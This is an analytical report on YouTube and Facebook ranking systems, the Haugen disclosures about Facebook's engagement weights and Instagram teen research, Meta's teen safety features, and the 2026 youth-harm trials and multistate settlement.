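YouTube had moved beyond simple watch time before 2019. It said its system also used likes, dislikes, viewer surveys and "time well spent". The Star's *To answer critics, YouTube tries a new metric* (2019) described a further internal measure, "quality watch time", which was meant to identify constructive videos and which the company was still working out how to use. YouTube has not published its full formula, but the effect of the demotion is roughly

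score = predicted watch time and satisfaction − penalty for borderline content

The penalty is zero for most videos, so the ranking objective stayed the same. An angry or misleading video that the classifier did not flag could still rise by holding viewers' attention. PPC Land reports that watch time, clicks and interactions still strongly influence recommendations.

The penalty also put little of YouTube's watch time at risk. According to the company, borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of American watch time, less than meditation videos. If all of that viewing had disappeared, many viewers would have watched something else instead, making the total loss even smaller. By comparison, Facebook's experiment with chronological feeds cut time spent by 20%. YouTube's executives had worried about engagement in 2016, but in 2019 they gave up very little of it to answer a very public criticism.

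### How much radicalization was there?

Most of the good data on recommendations dates from after the change, which makes Tufekci's claim about the earlier system hard to test. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), the study most often cited to support the claim, analyzed 72 million comments on 349 channels. People who had first commented only on milder channels, such as the "Intellectual Dark Web", consistently began to comment on white supremacist ones in later years. This is evidence of migration, but comments cannot show whether recommendations caused it. The study sampled recommendations only between May and July 2019. In that sample, YouTube's channel recommendations could lead to the white supremacist channels, but its video recommendations could not.

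Browsing records cover the earlier period. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, a 2020 study of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, found that people watched little far-right content on YouTube and that those who did also read far-right material elsewhere, which suggests they were looking for it. But the records show what people clicked, not what YouTube recommended to them, so they cannot rule out that recommendations helped create that interest.

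In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of recommendations from that of users' own choices. For each of 125 real users, they had four automated accounts watch the first 60 videos in the user's viewing history from 2021 and 2022. One account then continued with the user's actual history, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos, and far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos. An audit by Haroon and colleagues with 100,000 automated accounts was less reassuring. According to *The cultural ecology of social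 media*, it found that recommendations came to match a user's inferred politics, though problematic channels remained rare.

Slanted recommendations may not change people's opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants chose videos from recommendations that either balanced two political sides or favored the side they had just watched by three to one. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarizing effect on their opinions. The researchers made the slant stronger than YouTube's own, so the result has some bearing on the system before 2019. But a session of 15 to 30 minutes can't reproduce months of viewing or reveal effects on a few vulnerable people.

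Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, compared 52 Americans whose willingness to support illegal or violent action for a cause grew between 2021 and 2022 with 286 whose views were stable. The videos that the first group watched contained 13% more language of grievance and 7% more anger. But both fell in that group's viewing over the year, when they should have risen if the group had been moving steadily toward more extreme videos. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, ran a preliminary test with 100 automated browsers. They report that visiting misinformation articles on other sites made YouTube's recommendations slightly more similar to known false claims. The increase was 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and a video debunking a claim could also score as similar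 to it.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Tufekci's. In late 2018 YouTube often recommended conspiracy videos to people watching ordinary news channels, and it served extremist videos to people who already watched them. There is little evidence that it radicalized users on a large scale. It may have radicalized a small number before 2019, and Chen and colleagues point out that the resentment they measured in 2018 could partly reflect earlier recommendations.

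### YouTube's rules since 2019

YouTube has since relaxed some of its removal rules. In June 2023 it stopped taking down false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. In September 2025 it said it would give creators banned under former rules on COVID-19 and elections a chance to rejoin the platform.

Those decisions concern removal rather than ranking. YouTube still says on its website that it demotes borderline content, and it cites the 70% fall from 2019. Demotion matters more when a company removes less, because it is then the main limit on how far a false video spreads. Faddoul and colleagues stopped collecting data in February 2020, when conspiratorial recommendations were rising again, so their results can't show how strictly YouTube has demoted borderline content since.

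## The Haugen disclosures

Researchers studying YouTube had to infer how its ranking worked from the videos it recommended. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, gave the public an inside view of how that company ranked posts. She had led product work on a team dealing with political misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage. Before leaving that spring, she copied tens of thousands of pages from Facebook's internal network, including research presentations, memos and staff discussions. She gave them to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories based on them on 13 September. Other news organizations received redacted copies in October.

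Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. According to the transcript in Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies* (2021), she said Facebook had repeatedly faced conflicts between profits and public safety and consistently chosen profits. "Until the incentives change Facebook will not change," she told the senators, and asked them to legislate. The documents are more mixed than her summary, since they include cases in which executives refused a fix to protect engagement and others in which they accepted one.

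### Ranking for "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favor what it called meaningful social interactions. Adam Mosseri, who then ran News Feed and later became head of Instagram, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the software would prioritize posts likely to start conversations. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. He said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends.

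Facebook also had a commercial reason, which it publicized less. Users were commenting, liking and resharing less in 2017, and they had been writing fewer posts for years. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the company responded by creating the new metric that December. Some staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) published the point values that Facebook assigned to interactions, taken from the leaked documents. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5. A significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by factors that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. It measured its success in these points and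 organized the feed to produce more of them.

Two invented posts show the effect. One is a photo of a neighbor's new puppy, and the other blames immigrants for a town's housing shortage. The percentages are the predicted chances that one user will take each action, and the score is the weighted sum without the multipliers.

| Action | Points | Puppy photo | Housing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
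| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% (love) | 6% (angry) |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1% | 3% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| **Score** | | **0.85** | **1.70** |

The user is six times as likely to like the puppy post, but the housing post scores twice as high. Most of its score comes from comments, including angry ones.

The change met Facebook's business needs. In tests from August 2018, people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends and family more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

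### What staff found, and what they could change

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official in the fall of 2018 to say that the new ranking rewarded his company's most divisive work. He cited a post about things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's own data scientists raised similar concerns. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. When they surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

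Political parties had also noticed the effects of the ranking change. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the change. If the team was right, the ranking affected what people wrote as well as what they read.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses the documents to trace the history of Facebook's emoji reactions. In 2017, Facebook began counting each reaction as five likes, while telling a reporter that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". A staff member warned early on that the extra weight could favor spam and clickbait. By 2019 data scientists had confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

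The high scores also undermined moderation. Facebook often demoted a harmful post by halving its score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion, and those stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

Staff proposed many changes to the formula. The table gives the main ones that Hagey and Horwitz or Merrill and Oremus describe.

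| Proposed change | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| Count angry reactions for less than other reactions | Refused twice in 2019, then cut the weight to zero in September 2020 |
| Remove the angry button | Kept it |
| Stop rewarding civic and health posts for comments and shares expected further along a chain of reshares | Adopted in spring 2020 |
| Extend that change to other posts | Zuckerberg refused to launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions |
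| Stop counting one-character comments, each worth 15 likes | Adopted in 2020 |
| Limit the weight on live video, which could reach 600 | Capped it at 60 after the Capitol riot of January 2021 |
| Put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Began expanding tests in August 2021 |

According to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg made approval of the broader reshare fix depend on how it would affect the score that staff blamed for the problem. This is the clearest evidence for Haugen's charge.

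The angry reaction was a different kind of failure, in which Facebook put off a fix that did not reduce user activity. It delayed apparently because managers were reluctant to treat some emotions as worse than others. When Facebook finally stopped counting angry reactions, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. But the fix had a limited effect on ranking. Under the weights Facebook adopted in September 2020, angry reactions counted for zero and love reactions for two. If the other weights stayed the same, the housing post would still outscore the puppy post by 1.40 to 0.73.

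Facebook made all these changes before the *Journal* published anything, so the leak did not cause them. Internal research was a major cause. Public anger over the riot probably contributed to the limit on live video and the later tests on political posts.

### Would a different ranking have reduced harm?

During the 2020 US election, Facebook let academics run experiments on users who had agreed to take part. In one, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users for three months from late September. They showed a random group on each platform the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. These chronological feeds reduced the time users spent on each platform.

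On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people fewer uncivil posts and more posts from politically moderate friends. But on both platforms, people saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and their hostility to the other side did not change significantly. In a companion experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds, a much stronger version of the change Facebook's data scientists had wanted. Those users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and learned less about current events, but their opinions did not measurably change.

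In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected, also in *Science*, that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, partway through the experiment. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of the news people saw fell by about a quarter while these changes were in force. For much of the study, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking, so their results cannot show that the ordinary ranking also kept out more unreliable news than a chronological feed. Bagchi's finding also suggests that Facebook could reduce misinformation by changing its ranking.

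Whatever their dates, the experiments would also have been limited by changing the feeds of only a small group. Everyone else's feed stayed the same, so publishers and political parties had as much reason as before to provoke people. If the Polish party was right about why it had turned negative, much of the harm came from what the ranking encouraged people to write, and the experiments could not have detected it. They also lasted only three months, which is a short time to change an adult's politics.

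Most of Facebook's staff wanted to keep the ranking and change its weights, not switch to a chronological feed. The change to the angry reaction's weight shows that this approach could reduce exposure to bad material. It is unknown whether the change also made anyone less angry or better informed.

### What the Instagram surveys asked

The story that caused the most alarm was *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021). Published on 14 September 2021, it quoted an internal slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

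The figure comes from a survey of Instagram users aged 13 and over in six countries, which staff presented in November 2019. *The Facebook Files on Instagram harms*, a skeptical commentary on the slides, puts the total sample at 22,410. The famous line is based on far fewer people, according to Facebook's notes on the presentation. Each person answered six yes-or-no questions, chosen at random from a longer list, about whether they had experienced a particular problem in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Those who said yes to at least one then answered further questions about one of their problems, including whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had had no impact.

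Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered these questions about body image. About a third said Instagram had made the problem worse, 22% said it had made it better, and 45.5% said it had no impact. Even if the girls had been a random sample, the margin of error on the "worse" figure would be at least seven percentage points, and chance could explain why more girls chose "worse" than "better".

A second study, from October 2019, surveyed 1,296 teenagers in the United States and 1,309 in the United Kingdom. According to Facebook's notes, the main question was, "In the past month, have you felt or experienced any of the following?" The options included feeling lonely, feeling unattractive, feeling "like you're not good enough" and wanting to kill oneself. Respondents were then asked whether any of these feelings had started on Instagram. The *Journal* reported that among teenagers with suicidal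 thoughts, 6% of the Americans and 13% of the British traced them to the app. Facebook replied that the calculation roughly doubled the percentages by leaving out everyone who said none of their problems had started on Instagram. Sixteen respondents, about 1% of everyone surveyed, said their suicidal thoughts had started there.

The finding that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression came from focus groups with 40 teenagers, whom the company had recruited because they were struggling. The company called this reaction "unprompted" on its slide, but the moderators' guide included the question "How might social media make someone's mental health worse?"

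Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, set out the company's main objection in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021). She pointed out that the one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems. On the other 11 problems in the same chart, including loneliness, anxiety and eating issues, more of the affected girls said Instagram had helped than said it had made things worse. Among girls who had felt sad, for example, 57% said it had helped and 9% said it had made things worse. None of the research measured cause and effect.

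She was right about the denominator, which many retellings dropped, although the *Journal* had specified that the slide concerned girls who experienced the problem. Her other figures are no stronger than the one she criticized, because they come from the same small, unrepresentative groups, and a teenager who says Instagram helps with loneliness could be as mistaken as one who says it hurts. Facebook published these two presentations but not its larger surveys from 2021, which matched tens of thousands of people's answers to records of what they saw and how long they spent on Instagram, and would have been more informative.

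The documents are better evidence of what managers knew. Top executives had reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it. In August 2021, two senators asked Facebook for its studies of young people's mental health. The company replied with a six-page letter but did not include the studies, saying that its research was confidential and that experts had not agreed on how much screen time was too much.

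Instagram's researchers had suggested showing teenagers less celebrity content about fashion and beauty and more from close friends. One employee asked whether Instagram wasn't mostly about celebrities' perfect lives. Some researchers struggled to get colleagues to see how serious their findings were. A former researcher told the *Journal*, "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses."

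### Project Daisy

Teenagers in focus groups had said that like counts made them anxious. In a project code-named Daisy, the company tested hiding the number of likes on other people's posts while letting users see the totals on their own posts.

On Instagram, the change reduced revenue by about 1% (±0.9 points) and ad clicks by about the same amount. People used the app less and had more trouble telling which posts were popular, and some had treated popularity as a sign of quality. A smaller test on Facebook in Australia found no clear effect on revenue.

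Likes mattered less to people in the Daisy test, and teenagers described good effects on themselves and others. But staff told Zuckerberg in a 2020 presentation, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." Calling the decision a judgment call, the researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020 and dropping it on Facebook, where teenagers were a small minority.

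Instagram missed that date. Staff considered blocking the launch because Daisy had failed to meet commercial targets. Senior executives argued that launching it would improve the company's image, and a note for a meeting with Zuckerberg predicted that journalists and parents would see "a strong positive indication that Instagram cares about its users". In May 2021 the company introduced hidden like counts on Instagram and Facebook as a setting that users had to find and turn on.

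Making hidden like counts optional was defensible given the test results, since some people found hidden counts annoying and nobody had measured a gain in well-being. The reasoning is more troubling. Daisy is an unusually well-documented case of reputation-driven safety, in which concern for reputation led executives to favor a change parents would notice over one they had reason to think would work. Making it optional also avoided most of the revenue loss. Hidden likes for teenagers returned in Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settlement sparks social media changes for teens* (2026).

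### New protections for teenagers, 2021 to 2025

The quickest result of the leak was that Facebook paused its development of Instagram Kids, a version of Instagram for children under 13. State attorneys general had objected to the plan in May 2021, but Mosseri still said it was in the works when the *Journal* interviewed him for its September story. The pause came on 27 September, less than two weeks after the story appeared. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* attributes the pause to the backlash, and the timing makes any other explanation unlikely.

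Other measures followed more slowly. Instagram introduced reminders to take a break in December 2021 and supervision tools for American parents in March 2022. Meta's *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024) announced tighter limits on the sensitive content that teenagers could see. In September 2024 the company began placing teenagers in Teen Accounts, which are private by default, restrict who can send messages, and use the strictest content setting. Users get a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes a day, and notifications are muted from 10 pm to 7 am. Anyone under 16 needs a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

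No law or court order required any of this, but reputation was no longer the only pressure. Dozens of states had sued Meta by then, using some of the documents Haugen leaked. Meta also announced Teen Accounts just before a House committee considered the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made platforms legally responsible for preventing some harms to minors.

Arturo Béjar, another former Facebook employee turned whistleblower, tested the new protections with the university research group Cybersecurity for Democracy. They published the results with campaign groups in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). Meta's website listed 53 safety features or updates for Instagram, and the team could test 47. They used test accounts to pose as teenagers, parents and hostile strangers and check whether each feature worked as Meta had described. A feature failed if it no longer existed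 or if a user could get around it in less than three minutes.

| Rating | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Unavailable or easily circumvented | 30 |
| Yellow | Works, with serious limitations | 9 |
| Green | Works as described | 8 |

In March 2025 an adult account could message a teenager who did not follow it, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed this before the second round of tests that summer. A filter for offensive language let through a message that used a vulgar insult and urged the recipient to kill herself. Instagram also recommended that teenagers follow adult strangers, who could then message any teenager who did. The reminder to take a break, one of the features on Meta's list, no longer existed.

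The Independent's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* quoted Meta as calling the review "misleading, dangerously speculative". Meta said that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. It also said that the language filter covered only message requests. That answers part of the criticism, but Meta had also promised to filter comments, and an offensive comment posted by the testers stayed visible.

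The review counts features and does not measure harm. A minor tool that no longer exists counts as much toward the total as making every teenager's account private, which may protect far more people. Fairplay and its partners campaign for regulation, and they acknowledge that test accounts cannot show how often real teenagers encounter problems. Meta could be right that teenagers were safer on average even though most of its tools failed. It has the data to show this but has not even disclosed what share of parents use its controls.

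A follow-up led by Laura Edelson gave similar results in 2026. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 20 of 29 Instagram features failed, compared with 12 of 24 on TikTok, 10 of 22 on YouTube and 8 of 11 on Snapchat. The test also required that a child could realistically find each feature, so the Instagram figures are not directly comparable with those of 2025. Features on by default did best. Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* that the companies largely disputed the findings.

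Under its voluntary protections, Meta still chose what teenagers saw, using stricter filters. In December 2026, Instagram let American teenagers opt out of its algorithm, but *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes this as the first change under the settlement.

### Did the leak make Meta study less?

Zuckerberg responded to Haugen's testimony by writing that if people attack companies for studying their own effects, companies will conclude that it is safer not to study them. Within weeks, Facebook had closed some internal discussion groups on safety to most employees. The *Journal* reported that Facebook had also delayed some products for "reputational reviews", in which staff considered how critics might respond and whether the products could harm children.

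More serious allegations emerged in September 2025, when the *Washington Post* reported on documents that current and former Meta employees had given to Congress. The employees said that about six weeks after Haugen's leak, Meta had changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children and harassment. Meta suggested that researchers either involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

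Jason Sattizahn, who studied Meta's virtual reality products, said his manager ordered him to delete a recording made in Germany. In it, a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Another former researcher, Cayce Savage, told senators that Meta neglected child safety until regulators were watching and then promoted features it knew were ineffective.

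Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples. It said privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including studies of young people's safety. The approvals are good evidence that research continued, but they do not address the claim that lawyers influenced what researchers could ask or write down.

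Meta's reluctance may also predate the leak. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, a 2020 study called Project Mercury found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project, and the filings say that staff internally blamed the result on negative media coverage of the company. Meta says that the study's method was flawed. This criticism has some force, because participants knew they had quit Facebook and may have expected to feel better, but Meta could have run a better study if it wanted to know the answer.

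## The youth-harm trials and Meta's 2026 settlement

Meta's voluntary protections left the company in charge of what teenagers saw and what outsiders could learn about it. State attorneys general could challenge that control because they can demand documents and sue. In November 2021, two months after the first stories based on Haugen's documents, a bipartisan group of them announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people, citing the reports about Meta's own research. Many had already objected to Instagram Kids that May, and the leak gave them evidence that managers had known about the risks.

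In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court in California, and others sued in their own courts. The 33 states alleged that Meta had built features it knew would harm young users, misled the public about the harm, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to a later order by the federal court, published by FindLaw. New Mexico sued separately that December, after investigators posing as children online received sexual messages from adults.

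Thousands of families and school districts also sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap. Courts began with a few test cases, called bellwethers, whose results help both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth.

### Suing over design instead of posts

The plaintiffs argued that the companies had made a dangerous product, because under Section 230 a family could not expect to win by arguing that strangers' posts about extreme dieting had made their daughter ill. They said the defect lay in features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, which the companies built themselves and which keep a child on the app whatever the posts are about. Under this theory, a company has the ordinary duties of a manufacturer to design with reasonable care and to warn of dangers it knows about.

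A federal appeals court had accepted a version of this argument in 2021. Snapchat offered a filter that showed how fast the user was moving, and three young men died in a car crash soon after one of them opened the app to record their speed. Parents sued Snap for encouraging dangerous driving. The court held that Section 230 did not apply, because Snap could have designed a safer product without altering anything its users posted.

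Claims of deception avoid Section 230 more easily. When Meta tells parents that Instagram is safe, Meta is the speaker.

Judges disagreed about which design claims Section 230 bars. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of the multistate case, ruled feature by feature on the families' claims in 2023. She let them sue over weak age checks, poor parental controls and filters that alter faces, but held that Section 230 protected the endless feed and the algorithms that fill it. Carolyn Kuhl, the judge handling the Los Angeles cases, allowed a broader claim of negligence because the plaintiffs alleged that the features harmed children regardless of content. Massachusetts' highest court also ruled that Section 230 does not bar claims about Meta's own design, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Meta Must Face Massachusetts Lawsuit Over Teen Addiction Claims*.

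Critics think the distinction between design and content is artificial. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that plaintiffs' lawyers relabeled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. An endless feed of dull posts would not keep anyone awake, so the harm must depend at least partly on the content. Reason (2026) adds that attorneys general had been fighting platforms' immunity for nearly two decades, and that cases against platforms bring states more money and attention than prosecuting individual criminals.

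EPIC (2025), a privacy group, defended the theory in a brief supporting Massachusetts. It said courts have applied Section 230 only to claims that would create a "moderator's dilemma", in which fear of liability pushes a platform either to delete anything doubtful or to give up moderating. Meta can stop sending notifications at night without reviewing any posts. The International Center for Law and Economics replied in an opposing brief that the state's claims conflict with the First Amendment and would significantly damage online speech.

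The design theory is most convincing for features that work the same way whatever the content, such as notifications. It is least convincing for ranking, because choosing which posts to put first resembles an editor's work. This makes ranking, which has the most influence over what users see, the hardest part of the product to challenge in an American court.

### The verdicts of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law by misleading the public about children's safety and exploiting children's inexperience. The jury set the penalty at $375 million, which corresponds to 75,000 violations at the state's maximum of $5,000 each. Meta said it would appeal. A separate privacy trial led to New Mexico's $25 billion judgment later that year.

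The next day a Los Angeles jury decided the first of the families' cases. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that compulsive use had worsened her depression and her distress about her body. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Because of Section 230, the jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen and consider only how the companies designed and ran their services. Meta blamed her troubles on a difficult home life, and YouTube said it was closer to television than to social media.

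The jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn users of dangers they knew about. It assigned 70% of the fault to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) said the two verdicts had ended the industry's freedom to harm children.

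The verdict required Meta to pay $4.2 million, which the company earns in about 11 minutes. The verdict mattered because many similar cases were pending. If 2,000 other plaintiffs each won the same amount from Meta, the company would owe them $8.4 billion.

In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed the next month (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube was appealing too (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The appeals, still pending in late 2026, could decide whether the design theory survives in California.

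### Eight days in Oakland

The states' federal case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, and another 25 states expected trials later, according to the Free Speech Center.

On the second day the jury heard from Arturo Béjar, the whistleblower who had tested Instagram's teen safety features. He worked on user safety at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a consultant in 2019. In a 2021 company survey, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance on the app in the previous week. Béjar emailed Zuckerberg about such findings that October and says he got no reply. Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told* reported his testimony that Zuckerberg ignored calls to prioritize children's safety while publicly promoting Meta's safety work. "I feel that you just cannot trust Mark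 Zuckerberg with kids," he said. His account was important to the deception claim, which depended on what Meta's leaders knew when they reassured the public.

Meta settled on 26 August, although the trial was due to run through October. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes James Steyer, founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who attributed the settlement to the evidence emerging at trial, pending legislation in California and "the prospect of paying real money". Meta had warned that the litigation could cost it as much as $1.4 trillion, according to *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (Kosseff, 2026). The settlement also spared Meta two more months of damaging testimony. Liability and bad publicity both gave Meta reason to settle, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

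### The terms

Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and several territories joined the settlement. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) counts 51 attorneys general. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also lists Guam, which makes 52 (EFF, 2026). Texas made its own deal with Meta, while Florida and New Mexico continued their cases. Florida's attorney general said the other states had settled for "peanuts".

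Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement lasts ten years, and its main terms go well beyond the voluntary Teen Accounts of 2024.

| Subject | Teen Accounts, 2024 | Settlement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Reminder to leave after 60 minutes | Limit of two hours across Instagram and Facebook, with pauses after 60 and 90 minutes |
| Night | No notifications from 10 pm to 7 am | The same, plus no access from midnight to 6 am except for messages |
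| School hours | No restriction | No notifications from 8 am to 3 pm on weekdays from mid-August to mid-June |
| Like counts | Hidden if the user chooses | Hidden by default |
| Feed | Ranked by Meta | Ranked by Meta, with an optional chronological feed |
| Age | Mainly the user's stated date of birth | A check on every user, adults included |
| Outside review | None required | An independent auditor |

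The two-hour limit does not count video or audio lasting at least 22 minutes. Teenagers cannot switch off the time limits themselves. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can loosen the restrictions, but needs the teenager's permission to make them stricter. The settlement also bans filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and teenagers can turn off autoplay.

Most of these protections depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. Within a year, it must check the age of every Instagram and Facebook user in the participating states. Anyone who opens an account and doesn't complete a check within 14 days gets the teen restrictions, whatever age they give.

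The settlement limits how often the checks may misclassify a minor as an adult. For commercially available methods, the limit after one year is 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. Meta's own methods have looser limits of 7% and 14% in the first year, falling to 5% and 10% in the second. These rates exclude teenagers who cheat the check, though Meta must monitor accounts for signs of cheating. The settlement doesn't limit how often adults may be misclassified as minors, but an adult placed in a teen account can appeal.

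Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices jointly choose the auditor, who can examine Meta's systems, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, an organization of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, the attorneys general would know far more than when they relied on leaks, but parents and independent researchers would still depend on what Meta chose to publish. Journalists would have little chance of discovering that a protection had failed.

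### What Meta will pay

The published totals differ because some include payments that Meta may never make. PPC Land cites the New Jersey attorney general's figures of $12.1 billion guaranteed and $17.1 billion at most. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) adds the $1 billion Texas deal to reach a potential total of about $18 billion.

| Payment | Amount | Share of Meta's 2025 revenue |
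|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed to the multistate group | $12.1 billion | 6.0% |
| Guaranteed, plus Texas | $13.1 billion | 6.5% |
| Maximum to the multistate group | $17.1 billion | 8.5% |
| Maximum, plus Texas | $18.1 billion | 9.0% |

Even the maximum settlement payment is no larger a share of Meta's revenue than the FTC's 2019 penalty, which had not worried investors. Newsday reported that Meta's shares closed up about 1% on the day of the settlement. Investors may have expected worse, since Meta had been warning of liability in the trillions.

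The product changes may not cost much either. Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles that teenagers bring in no more than about 1% of Meta's revenue. They matter more to Meta as future adult users, and limiting their use could weaken habits that would later earn the company money.

Meta owes the remaining $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by substantially equivalent restrictions and comparable payments. Meta would then also extend the night block and tighten the daily limit. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta argued that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. This is a problem for voluntary safety work, because a company that limits use on its own may lose users without making them safer. But the clause also serves Meta's commercial interests by giving the states a financial reason to restrict its rivals. Keller calls the payment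 a bounty and could find no precedent for it.

### Free speech and the evidence of harm

Kosseff objects that the states used a lawsuit to obtain restrictions they could not constitutionally impose by law. In 2025 a federal appeals court provisionally blocked a California rule on showing like counts to minors, and under the settlement Meta now hides those counts from minors in 47 states. Kosseff calls this jawboning, meaning government pressure on a company to limit speech that the government cannot limit directly. The settlement describes Meta's agreement as voluntary, but Kosseff doubts that a company facing potentially ruinous liability had a free choice, and says Meta could not waive its users' rights in any case.

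EFF is particularly concerned about the settlement's terms on content. Meta already limited what teenagers could see about sex, drugs and self-harm, and it has removed information about abortion medication under its rules on restricted goods. Under the settlement, an attorney general who thinks Meta is applying such rules too loosely can take it to court. EFF also says the age checks threaten anonymity for adults, who receive no direct benefit from the settlement.

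These objections are stronger against the content terms and the age checks than against limits on late-night notifications, which have little to do with speech. No court has ruled on the objections. Neither Meta nor the states have a reason to challenge their own agreement, and Keller argues that affected users had no meaningful chance to do so.

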